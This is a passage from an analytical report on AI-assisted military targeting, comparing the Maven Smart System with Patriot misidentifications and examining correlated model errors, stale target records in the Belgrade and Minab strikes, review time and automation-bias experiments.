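No newer accuracy figure appears to be public. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, claims "high accuracy" for Maven's image models. Shabibi's November 2026 analysis found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but harm also depends on how many strikes a force carries out and how careful it is. The number of strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified, and Kraus notes that the program has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years.

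Outside scrutiny has become harder too. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that two members of Congress asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to justify deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office and his decision to classify its weapons reports, which used to be public. The Pentagon may have good calibration data for Maven, but outsiders can't check it.

### Was Patriot any easier to read?

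Patriot was opaque too, at least to its crews. The soldiers who fired at the Tornado saw a missile symbol, but not the criteria behind it or which of those criteria the jet had met. An engineer could have looked up the criteria, but that did not help the crew in the minute or less they had.

Crews still depended on the computer's label after the Army's later changes. According to Brookings, the Army's manual some 17 years later allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but said that they typically engaged ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The manual-only rule protects a jet if the computer classifies it as an aircraft, but a jet misclassified as an anti-radiation missile, as the Tornado was, could still be engaged in automatic mode.

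Operators have dealt with unexplained labels before, but a learned classifier adds a confidence score, which appears to show how far to trust the label. Patriot crews learned how far to trust their system from training and commanders, and the Army could change both after 2003. But a score of 95 percent seems to describe the specific object, so an operator who has heard that the model does badly in snow may still think the score is reliable for that object.

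In Small Wars Journal, Ruzic proposes showing the score with a margin based on the training data, such as "92% confident with ±15% calibration error". That is better than a bare number, but a margin based on familiar conditions is likely to be too narrow in unfamiliar ones, when the operator most needs it. Recent local results would be more useful, such as "160 of the last 200 launcher nominations checked in this area were launchers". The checkers would have to choose those 200 at random, since checking mostly easy cases would make the model look better than it is.

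The change is greater for investigators, who after a wrong strike would need the exact image and the exact version of the model that labelled it. Maven's team retrained models overnight in 2022 and, according to The Economist's review, cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for Ukraine, so the right version may be hard to find. For this reason, Ruzic wants contracts to require unalterable logs of sensor and model inputs.

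With those records, investigators could rerun the model thousands of times, changing one thing at a time, such as the snow, the camera angle or a missing turret. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) argues for this kind of test because existing aerial image datasets vary too many things at once to show why a detector fails in a new place. The results could be more precise than anything the RAF Board had, but they would cover only the changes somebody thought to try.

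Fixing a learned classifier is also less certain than fixing a written criterion. An engineer who narrows a written criterion can work out which flight paths it no longer covers. Retraining a model on more pictures of snow may correct the error that caused the accident, but it can also change how the model classifies objects unrelated to snow, so engineers have to test the whole model again.

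## One picture with many users

In 2003, Patriot's wrong labels reached only a few crews. Far more people see a label on an AI-fused picture, so by the time engineers retrain a faulty classifier, many people may have already used its wrong labels in their plans.

When many users share one picture, the same error can recur in many decisions, and plans or reports based on a label can outlast the label. But more people also have a chance to notice that the label is wrong.

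### Who uses Maven, and for what

James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that the Maven Smart System had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000, Harper reported. All US combatant commands, the top-level headquarters that run military operations, use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, said its users ranged from forward-deployed operators to the president and raised the prospect of more than three million users.

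These totals probably include many people who seldom log in. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya quotes a rear admiral as saying that Central Command's region had 13,000 accounts but only 2,500 regular users, or about 19%. If that ratio held everywhere, 100,000 accounts would mean about 19,000 regular users, though one command is weak evidence for the rest.

NATO's version has more than 10,000 users, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. It became fully operational in June 2026, which opens the way to wider use across the headquarters under NATO's operational command, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It can run models from the French company Mistral and from Meta. It holds NATO's data on NATO's servers, according to Rozouvan's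 *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026), so a wrong label in the American system does not automatically appear in NATO's.

Even the American users may not all see the same picture. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026), sources describe fragmented deployments, and a Pentagon official did not say whether every combatant command could use the newest tools.

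During the Iran war, staffs used Maven to plan strikes and manage targets. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson says Maven can also search large libraries of intelligence reports, summarize them and draft courses of action. RUSI also lists estimating collateral damage and assessing strikes afterward among Maven's uses. According to Terrill, the Marine Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application.

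A wrong label can therefore influence both the decision to strike and the judgment of whether the strike worked. Suppose the platform labels a fuel truck as a launcher and an aircraft destroys it. An analyst who opens the same record afterwards will look for a wrecked launcher and may accept burned metal on a truck chassis as evidence of one. The staff then records a destroyed launcher, which makes the model appear correct. The Army made a similar mistake in 1991, when it recorded a Scud interception on a day when no missile had come.

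### The same error in 20 units

Suppose 20 units each have to judge an unfamiliar type of vehicle, and each has a 2 percent chance of getting it wrong. On average, 0.4 units (20 × 0.02) will get it wrong, whether they use 20 separate models or share one. But the possible outcomes are very different if the separate models err independently and the shared model gives every unit the same answer.

| Units that get it wrong | 20 independent models | One shared model |
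|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 98% |
| One | 27.2% | 0% |
| Two | 5.3% | 0% |
| Three to 19 | 0.7% | 0% |
| All 20 | About 1 in 10³⁴ | 2% |

If the units use independent models, there is a one in three chance that at least one unit makes the mistake, but almost no chance that they all make it together. Mistakes are rarer with a shared model, but each one affects every unit.

If every wrong judgment did the same harm, the two arrangements would be equally bad on average. The shared model is worse when units rely on each other to catch mistakes. A unit that misjudges the vehicle with its own model can ask a neighbor, whose independent model has a 98 percent chance of being right. If they share a model, the neighbor will repeat the error. Harm can also grow faster than the number of mistakes. An alliance might survive one strike on a member's trucks, but 20 in one night could end the joint operation.

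But the example assumes that sharing a model doesn't change its error rate. If twenty units each trained a model on their own pictures, each would have less data and probably a worse model. If the separate models had a 3 percent error rate and the shared one 1 percent, sharing would reduce the expected number of units in error from 0.6 to 0.2.

It is uncertain how closely Maven matches the shared case. CSIS says that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took on producing computer-vision models under a 2022 arrangement, which suggests that many commands use the same ones. But a shared weakness causes an accident only under certain conditions. If 20 units photograph 20 different vehicles from different angles, the same model may identify some of them correctly. Patriot batteries probably also shared the classification criteria that the Tornado met, but only one battery fired at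 it.

For cases between the two extremes, a standard formula estimates how many independent judgments a group is worth:

*effective number* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judgments and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. With a correlation of 0.25, 20 units are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding units hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is four in this case.

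### How much AI models' errors overlap

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this correlation for language models. Agents running on the same model answered 50 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.68, which made ten such agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation was 0.59 for agents using Llama and 0.83 for those using Mistral.

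When ten agents bet against one another in a simulated market, the market was right 67.6 percent of the time, with a margin of 5.2 points. One agent working alone was right 70.2 percent of the time. The difference is within the margin, so the market may not have been worse than a single agent, but using ten agents brought no measurable improvement.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains, in its summary of earlier work, that institutions using the same model make perfectly correlated errors in theory. Language models' errors can be less correlated because the models often choose words with some randomness. A typical image detector runs without randomness, so two commands that give the same detector the same image should get the same error.

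Using different models may help less than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, and found on three datasets that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. After the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, promised that the Pentagon would never again be "single-threaded" on one AI model. Using several leading models protects it against losing a supplier, but not necessarily against an error the models share.

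But a high correlation does not prove that models got their weaknesses from each other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that some questions are harder for every model. Suppose two models get every easy question right and 60 percent of the hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors on hard questions are independent, they will both be wrong on 8 percent of all questions, twice the 4 percent expected from their overall accuracy alone. Across all questions, the correlation between their errors will be 0.25.

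The joint failure is equally dangerous to a commander whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If two image models fail because they were trained on the same desert pictures, a model trained on snowy scenes may help. If they fail because a tarpaulin hides the vehicle, a third image model probably won't help, and the staff needs another kind of sensor.

We can't infer the correlation between military sensor models from these experiments on language models. The 2026 market study attributes much of the overlap to preference optimization, which trains a language model to produce answers people prefer. Ordinary image detectors aren't trained this way. But detectors can share training pictures, labelling mistakes and gaps, so we have no reason to assume their errors are independent either. The Pentagon could measure the correlation for each type of target by running its detectors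 on the same labelled images.

It could also look for a second model that makes different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A buyer who compares only overall accuracy would see no reason to keep two of them. The paper studies the theoretical limits on how different the errors of accurate models can be, so some overlap may be unavoidable.

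### Copies that outlast the label

Suppose an old database lists a warehouse as an ammunition store, and Maven displays that label. One planner adds the warehouse to a target list, another counts it when estimating how many aircraft a raid needs, and a language model includes it in a brief. Then an analyst learns that the building is now a clinic and changes the label. The correction will appear on a map linked to the live record, but not in a saved slide, a printed order or the brief.

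Soldiers are making more of these products themselves. *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (2026), from the US military's news service DVIDS, describes a course in which soldiers learn to build applications and AI agents on Maven. One student, a technical writer, wants to automate operations orders using a large collection of past orders. This would save a lot of work, but an old order could bring a withdrawn label back into a new order.

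Units also copy each other's products. When the 166th Regional Support Group was preparing to replace another unit, trainers gave it copies of that unit's Maven products. DVIDS's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026) says this put the 166th months ahead of schedule. The 166th is a support unit, but the same practice in a targeting staff could leave two copies of a label with different people responsible for each.

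Even a reliable correction process will miss some copies. If 20 units each make five products from the same label, a correction has to reach 100 products. If each product has a 95 percent chance of being updated, independently of the others, about five will keep the old label, and the chance of reaching all 100 is 0.6 percent. At 99 percent, an average of one product will still be outdated.

### What a correction requires

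Somebody must have the authority to change the label. If any of 100,000 users could change it, one person's mistake would spread as quickly as a model's. But if only the original author can change it, an urgent correction may wait until that person is back on duty. In NATO, that authority may belong to another country, since members can restrict how the alliance uses the intelligence they supply.

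One compromise is to let any user mark a label as disputed, which would hold pending strikes until the owner decides. Some disputes will be mistaken, though, and a real launcher may drive away during the delay.

If the model is at fault, correcting one label is not enough. Branko Ruzic argues in Small Wars Journal that commanders should know in advance who can suspend an AI system and how their units would work without it. Units should also practice suspending the system and working without it, because a new safeguard can contribute to an accident. According to John Hawley, Patriot's launcher standby procedure did so in the F/A-18C case.

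Suspending a model also leaves its earlier labels in place. Hvylya reports that the NGA had stored one billion AI detections by mid-2025. If a faulty model had mislabelled one in 10,000 of them, staff would have to find 100,000 wrong labels. They could narrow the search only if each label recorded which model version produced it.

The platform also needs to record every target list, brief and order that relied on the label, so that staff can recall the label. Provenance only traces the label back to its sources. SIGNAL Media describes a NATO feature that partly meets this need. If a country supplies an image marked "not for targeting", staff can attach a tag that keeps the image out of targeting workflows, so nobody has to remember the restriction. But the tag does not carry over if a planner looks at the image and types "ammunition store" into an order.

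With a record of use, the platform can send correction notices to the people who need them. Suppose the system processes 5,000 targets a day and analysts correct 2 percent of them. If every user received all 100 corrections, people would soon ignore them. A planner with a strike pending on the warehouse needs the notice immediately and should have to acknowledge it. Anyone who has already struck the building needs it too, because the damage assessment is now wrong and there may be civilian casualties to investigate.

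Someone also has to correct the original database. Otherwise the next automatic import may turn the clinic back into an ammunition store.

CSIS describes how users validate AI labels in Maven, but not how a changed label reaches plans that already depend on it. If those plans aren't updated, someone working from yesterday's list can act on the old label even after the correction appears on everyone's map.

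### More people who might notice

If *n* people look at a label and each has an independent chance *q* of noticing an error, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 100 people each have an independent 1 percent chance of noticing an error in a shared picture, the chance that at least one of them notices it is about 63 percent. A small crew lacks this advantage, so a large audience could be a safeguard.

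But the users have to know different things. A hundred users who see the same yellow box and the same outdated record are much less useful than one who drove past the clinic last week. Users also have to report the errors they notice. If only one in ten of those who notice the error reports it, the chance that anyone does falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent. Some may stay silent because they assume that a label so many people have seen must have been checked.

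The number of users is also a poor guide to how many people look at any one target. Stanley mentions hundreds of people using shared resources at the same time, but many Maven users work on supplies or budgets and have no reason to examine a warehouse in another region.

As the Vincennes and Gettysburg cases showed, one person's correct observation does not by itself lead to an order to stop firing. More observers help only if one of them can quickly reach somebody who can stop the strike.

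### The case for one picture

Using separate pictures can also lead to deaths, as the isolation of the battery that shot down the Tornado suggests. Larry Lewis found that someone in the force usually knew a fratricide target was friendly, which is a strong argument for sharing what people know.

Before Maven, staffs had to reconcile information from many systems by hand. Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, according to Defense One. Suppose eight systems each list the warehouse as an ammunition store and each has a 95 percent chance of receiving the correction. The chance that at least one keeps the old label is 34 percent. A unit using that system might attack a building that other units know is a clinic. With one live record, an analyst could fix the label once for everybody.

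This is a good argument for sharing records, but sharing them does not require everyone to depend on the same model. Armed forces can use one model or several, with either shared or separate records.

| | One live record | Separate records or copies |
|---|---|---|
| One model | An error reaches everyone, but so can a correction | An error reaches everyone, and staff must correct each copy |
| Several models with different errors | Users can see where the models disagree, and a correction reaches everyone | Errors vary, but nobody may compare them |

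One model with many separate copies is the worst combination, because errors spread automatically but corrections do not. A fragmented deployment could have this problem even if its owners call it a single picture.

The best arrangement is one live record with several models that make different errors. It costs more to build, and someone has to settle the models' disagreements. That may be manageable if the second model checks only targets close to approval. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 strikes a day, a 5 percent disagreement rate would give analysts about 17 cases a day to examine. The check would still miss any error that both models made.

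## Whether slower targeting catches the error

The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute at most, while a staff planning to bomb a bunker may have days, several reviewers and a military lawyer. If the extra time and review are enough to catch a wrong label, we can learn little about deliberate targeting from the shootdowns.

The most serious objection to the analogy is that slower targeting leaves time to catch the error, and it is partly right. In two days a staff can order a new satellite image, watch a building with a drone or call somebody who has been there. No Patriot crew could do anything like that. But the objection assumes that at least one reviewer asks whether the label is still true, and that the reviewers get the time.

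### Where the targeting cycle can catch a wrong label

*Joint Targeting*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on the subject, divides the work into six phases. The table follows a building through these phases that is listed in the records as a barracks but is now a clinic.

| Phase | What people do | Chance of catching the error |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | The commander decides what the campaign should achieve | None, since nobody is looking at single buildings yet |
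| Target development | Staff research the building, review the evidence and compare it with the no-strike list | The best chance, if somebody looks for new evidence |
| Capabilities analysis | Staff choose a weapon and estimate harm to civilians | Some, because people study recent images closely |
| Commander's decision | The commander approves a list and assigns forces | Small, unless the list carries a warning |
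| Mission planning and execution | Crews plan the attack and carry it out | Good if somebody watches the building first, poor for a cruise missile |
| Assessment | Analysts judge what the strike did | Too late for the clinic, but in time for other targets with the same fault |

In target development, staff put together a folder with images, coordinates and the reasons for attacking. Intelligence analysts then vet the target by judging whether the evidence supports the folder's description. Planners and lawyers validate it by checking that a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

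Vetting checks whether the building is a barracks, while validation mostly takes that as given. A lawyer who reads that the building is an enemy barracks will correctly conclude from that description that the force may attack it. The no-strike list covers protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies, but it helps only if somebody has added the clinic. An organization that failed to update the target record may have failed to update that list too.

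The estimate of civilian harm has a similar weakness. Staff must first positively identify the target, and the method then deals largely with the people and buildings around it. If staff mistake a clinic for a barracks, they will count the people inside as soldiers, so the estimate can be low even when the clinic is full.

The number of reviewers therefore overstates the number of checks on the label. If five people review a target and four take its identity from the folder, only the fifth has checked what the building is. If the fifth relies on the same old record the folder used, nobody has checked it independently.

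### An error that waiting does not correct

When air defense crews make a mistake, it is usually about what a moving object is or whose it is. In deliberate targeting, the typical mistake is about what a building is now used for. The coordinates may be exact, and the record may once have been correct.

The case for slower targeting is weaker when a target comes from a database than when it comes from a radar track. A radar keeps collecting evidence about a track, which is why the RAF Board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. A database entry gets no new evidence until someone collects it, and the entry becomes less reliable in the meantime.

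If 1 percent of the buildings on a list change their function each year, about 10 in 1,000 records will be wrong after one year. After seven years without a review, the figure is

1,000 × (1 − 0.99⁷) ≈ 68

The rate is invented, and many changes would be harmless, such as a barracks becoming a depot. But holding the list for another two days corrects none of the 68 errors unless the staff recheck the buildings in that time.

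### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On the night of May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 meters away.

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, explained the error to the House intelligence committee that July. The CIA had proposed the target, an agency whose street address it knew, but it had to locate that address on a map. An officer used two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None of them marked the agency's building or showed where the embassy now stood.

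The officer worked out the location by comparing house numbers on nearby streets and assuming the agency's street followed the same pattern. Soldiers learn this kind of technique to find their way to a distant point. It can lead someone to the right neighborhood, but Tenet called it totally inappropriate for aiming a bomb, because nearby streets can be numbered differently.

The staff then checked several databases for protected sites near the chosen point. The search found nothing because the embassy had moved in 1996 and the databases still listed its old address in another part of the city. American diplomats had visited the new building, but nobody had passed its location to the people who maintained the targeting records. Analysts also saw no flag or other marking in the satellite images that suggested an embassy.

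The databases agreed because they all contained the same outdated fact, so searching them for extra days would have produced the same answer.

One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the arms agency's headquarters, though he did not know that it was an embassy. According to the official accounts, he raised this with working-level contacts, including some at the American task force in Naples, and tried to get the location checked again. He was then away for several days, and called again when he returned and found that the strike was going ahead. His doubts did not reach any senior official who could have stopped the attack.

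So one person had enough time to notice a problem and raise it more than once. But he had only a suspicion, the target folder was already complete, and the people he called did not treat his suspicion as a reason to take the building off the list while someone settled the question.

The Chinese government did not accept that the bombing was an accident. In October 1999 the British newspaper The Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken reported that NATO had hit the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. American and British officials denied this. If the report was right, the bombing was not a misidentification and does not belong in this report. Tenet is more persuasive on how the embassy came to be hit, because he explains in detail how the wrong coordinates arose and admits embarrassing failures by his own agency, but he was also defending that agency.

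If the official account is right, the Belgrade strike is a strong counterexample to the idea that slow targeting alone catches wrong labels. The error had nothing to do with machine learning. The strike is weaker evidence of how often slow targeting misses such errors, because the usual process may have been better. The CIA did not normally prepare complete target packages on its own, and Tenet said this was the only target in the campaign that it had nominated alone.

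### The school at Minab, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab and its grounds. Counts of the dead range from 156 (Amnesty International) to at least 182 (Iranian state media).

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon official said it was still going on. Both the House and Senate versions of the annual defense bill contain language to force its release. For now, the public account rests mostly on anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and The New York Times.

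Their accounts agree that American databases still listed the school as part of a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Evidence that the listing was out of date had been building up for about a decade.

| When | Evidence of a change | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 or 2017 | Satellite images showed a barrier between school and base, and a separate entrance | The main targeting database stayed the same |
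| 2018 | Images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | The database stayed the same |
| 2019 | An American analyst recorded changes at the site | The note stayed in a separate intelligence system |
| Later years | Staff reviewed the building again | Nobody updated the database |
| Before the strike | Warnings marked some Iranian target records as outdated | Senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway |

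The 2019 note is the closest parallel to the doubting officer in the Belgrade case. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* explains that the note was stored in a system with no connection to the database planners used to develop targets. The analyst did the right thing, but the planners could have followed every step of their process without seeing the note.

The warnings about outdated records, by contrast, did reach the targeting system. CNN's sources said commanders approved flagged targets for "expediency" as the military rushed to build its lists, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. If the sources are right, the commanders chose speed even though the warnings gave them a reason to check.

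However, a warning that a record is old is much weaker than a note that the site has changed. A commander who sees the same warning on hundreds of records, most of them still correct, may start to treat it as a paperwork problem. The analyst's note would have given a specific reason to look at this building, but the targeting system contained only the general warning.

Newer software did not solve this. The old intelligence came from both the Modernized Integrated Database and MARS, its AI-powered replacement, and moving a record to a newer database does not update it.

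The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports, citing The New York Times, that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. That would date the images to about early 2019, but commercial images already showed the wall and the football pitch by then. The officials' images may have been older or less sharp than the accounts suggest, or people may have seen signs of a school without recognizing them. If they did not recognize the signs, a newer image would not have helped unless somebody had also asked what the building was.

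Accounts of AI's role have shifted since March, when officials played down new technology as a cause. Klare, summarizing Central Command's preliminary assessment, writes that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators named over-reliance on AI as one factor, along with old intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts.

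By that later account, some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence, which it did not do. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. The officials' statement in March and Bloomberg's report can both be true, because Maven may have worked as designed while people relied on it for a check it was not performing. There is no public evidence that it malfunctioned or that a model misidentified the school.

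Palantir has since added a function that searches the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* cites one unnamed person as saying that the function has already found some anomalies. This suggests that software can help with such checks and that other doubtful records existed. But to catch an error like the one at Minab, the function would need access to the system where an analyst had left a note, or a current image to compare with the record.

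A UN-backed fact-finding mission also examined the strike and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The White House dismissed the finding, which concerns the attack's legality and does not settle how much the staff's use of AI contributed.

Minab is stronger evidence than Belgrade against the claim that slower targeting catches such errors. The useful evidence was available for years, and comparing a 2018 image with the words "Revolutionary Guard facility" might have taken only a few minutes. The military had time to do this on almost any day between 2018 and the war, but it did not check this record.

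### How much time a target really gets

In February 2024, Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that one targeting officer estimated he could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. Her book quotes the same officer saying "Accept. Accept. Accept." At those rates, he had an average of 45 seconds per target with Maven and two minutes without it.

He averaged 45 seconds per target, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, according to the RAF Board. But he was approving potential targets for further work, not firing, and he could set a doubtful one aside without risking his life. His time per target may also have varied widely. If he spent 30 seconds on each of 79 easy targets, he would have about 20 minutes of the hour left for a hard one.

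But he could use those 20 minutes well only if he could tell which target was hard. The school at Minab would probably have looked easy, because it had exact coordinates, a long-standing military label and no contradicting note in the database. A reviewer who divides his time by how hard each target looks will rush through the incorrect labels that look most settled.

One person's estimate from before the Iran war also puts this officer's normal time for this step at two minutes before Maven helped him. By that estimate, the software shortened an already brief look rather than eliminating an hour of careful research.

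US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That interval doesn't show how long staff spent on each target, because they can review many at once and can start weeks before the first strike.

The time available per target depends on how many people review the list and for how long:

*review time per target = reviewers × hours each ÷ number of targets*

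Twenty people working ten hours a day for two weeks on a list of 1,000 targets can spend 2.8 person-hours on each, while ten people with a single ten-hour day can spend only six person-minutes. Both staffs could then support 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, so an observer could not tell from the number of strikes how long each staff had spent on a target.

In earlier conflicts, staff could take hours to draw up proposed target lists and check that each target suited the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven helped cut much of this work to minutes, people familiar with the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg, according to Zee News. Officials also said that the pace of the campaign left less time to complete checks before approval.

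The number of people reviewing targets matters as much as the time they have. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If both groups handled the same number of targets in the same time, each target got about a hundredth of the human working time. Much of the work eliminated was probably copying data between systems, which is no loss. But some of those 2,000 people also looked at the targets, and any of them might have questioned one.

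Central Command also had fewer people whose job was to ask such questions. The Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation staff map where civilians are and suggest ways to attack that endanger them less. ProPublica, as relayed by Straight Arrow News, reported that the administration cut about 90 percent of this work and reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, before bringing back a handful. At half an hour per target, ten people working ten-hour days could review 1,000 targets in five days, while one person would need 50 days. Officials involved in the investigation said that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site.

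If AI software does in minutes what used to take hours, a staff could strike as many targets as before and use the saved time to request new images. Commanders decide whether to use that time to check targets or to strike more of them. Officials' accounts suggest that in the opening of the Iran campaign, commanders used most of it to strike more targets.

### Whether people defer to the label

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept the machine's answer. Most military evidence on this comes from accidents, where we know the outcome but have to guess what people were thinking. Experiments can measure this tendency more directly.

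In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds, each with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden.

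In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described that adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

People's background in AI, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience, affected how often they changed their answers on an AI's advice. The predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25 percent and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. If the same holds for targeting staffs, a command that doubles its number of Maven users in a few months may have many people near the peak.

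The curve is fairly shallow, however, and it measures all changes of answer, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The participants also responded most to a human analyst whom the experimenters described as well tested, so some of the apparent trust in machines may be ordinary trust in a competent adviser.

The participants also did poorly at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to follow advice, so the results may exaggerate how readily a trained analyst would defer to it.

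Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They compared errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Public | Cadets |
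|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong, adjusted for background | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of trials counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often, even though they had more chances to do so. They were right more often during practice, and only someone with the right answer can be led to change it by wrong advice. The difference remains after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI.

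The last row is harder to interpret because the number of trials doesn't seem to match the paper's description of them. Kahn and colleagues describe the counted trials as those in which the AI contradicted the participant, and conclude that both groups were equally reluctant to accept good advice. But 702 people with five easy rounds each, about four-ninths of them with AI advice, would produce around 1,560 easy trials with advice. With two possible answers and advice that is right half the time, the AI should have contradicted people in only about half of those, yet the paper counts 1,592.

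So the count probably includes trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. This would also explain why the adjusted rates of following wrong advice are about twice the unadjusted ones, since the adjusted figures cover only the half of the trials in which the advice was wrong. If so, many of the people in the last row had already given the right answer and kept it. The finding about wrong advice still holds, because both groups were counted the same way, but the figure for rejected advice is a poor measure of distrust.

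Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training is a likely explanation for the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The groups also differ in other ways. The public respondents came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. The cadets all attended one American academy, and 45 percent of those invited took part, for a small amount of course credit.

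The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues count this as well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the cadets were trusting a reputation, as Patriot crews did in 2003.

Neither experiment closely resembles deliberate targeting. People had seconds to identify the aircraft, and a wrong answer killed nobody. They also gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas a Maven user usually sees the label first. Committing to an answer probably makes people more willing to stand by it, so the experiments may understate how much a targeting staff defers to the AI. A practical remedy is to have a reviewer identify the object before the platform shows its label.

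More accurate models may not reduce the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind with an aid that was consistently highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen the machine get 500 labels right has had little practice catching errors.

The experiments also tested only errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. They did not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The mistake officials describe at Central Command was an error of omission, since staff took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound. The West Point result therefore gives no assurance about the kind of deference investigators reportedly found in the Minab case.

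### Two services with similar machines

Individual habits explain only part of how much people trust a system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both have similar manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes, so differences in how crews use them must come largely from something other than the modes.

The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and its training taught crews to trust the system. The Navy gave people a larger role. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that IFF equipment might well be faulty and told them to get other aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply.

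This supports the view that an organization can set the level of trust through its default settings, staffing and training. That matters for Maven because a commander can change all three without changing the models. For example, a command could require a recent image before anyone approves a building as a target, or block approvals that rely on an old record until somebody renews the record.

The comparison is limited because Patriot and Aegis crews also differ in size, surroundings and the threats they expect, and two services are too few to separate the effects of these differences from those of doctrine. The 1991 manual also appeared three years after USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, so it may reflect what the Navy learned from that accident more than how the ship's crew had trained. The manual's skepticism also had an exception, since sailors were to assume that a contact was an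 enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use the Vincennes as a counterexample because its crew trusted their screens too little. Teaching a targeting staff to doubt the machine could likewise lead them to dismiss a correct warning that a building is a school.

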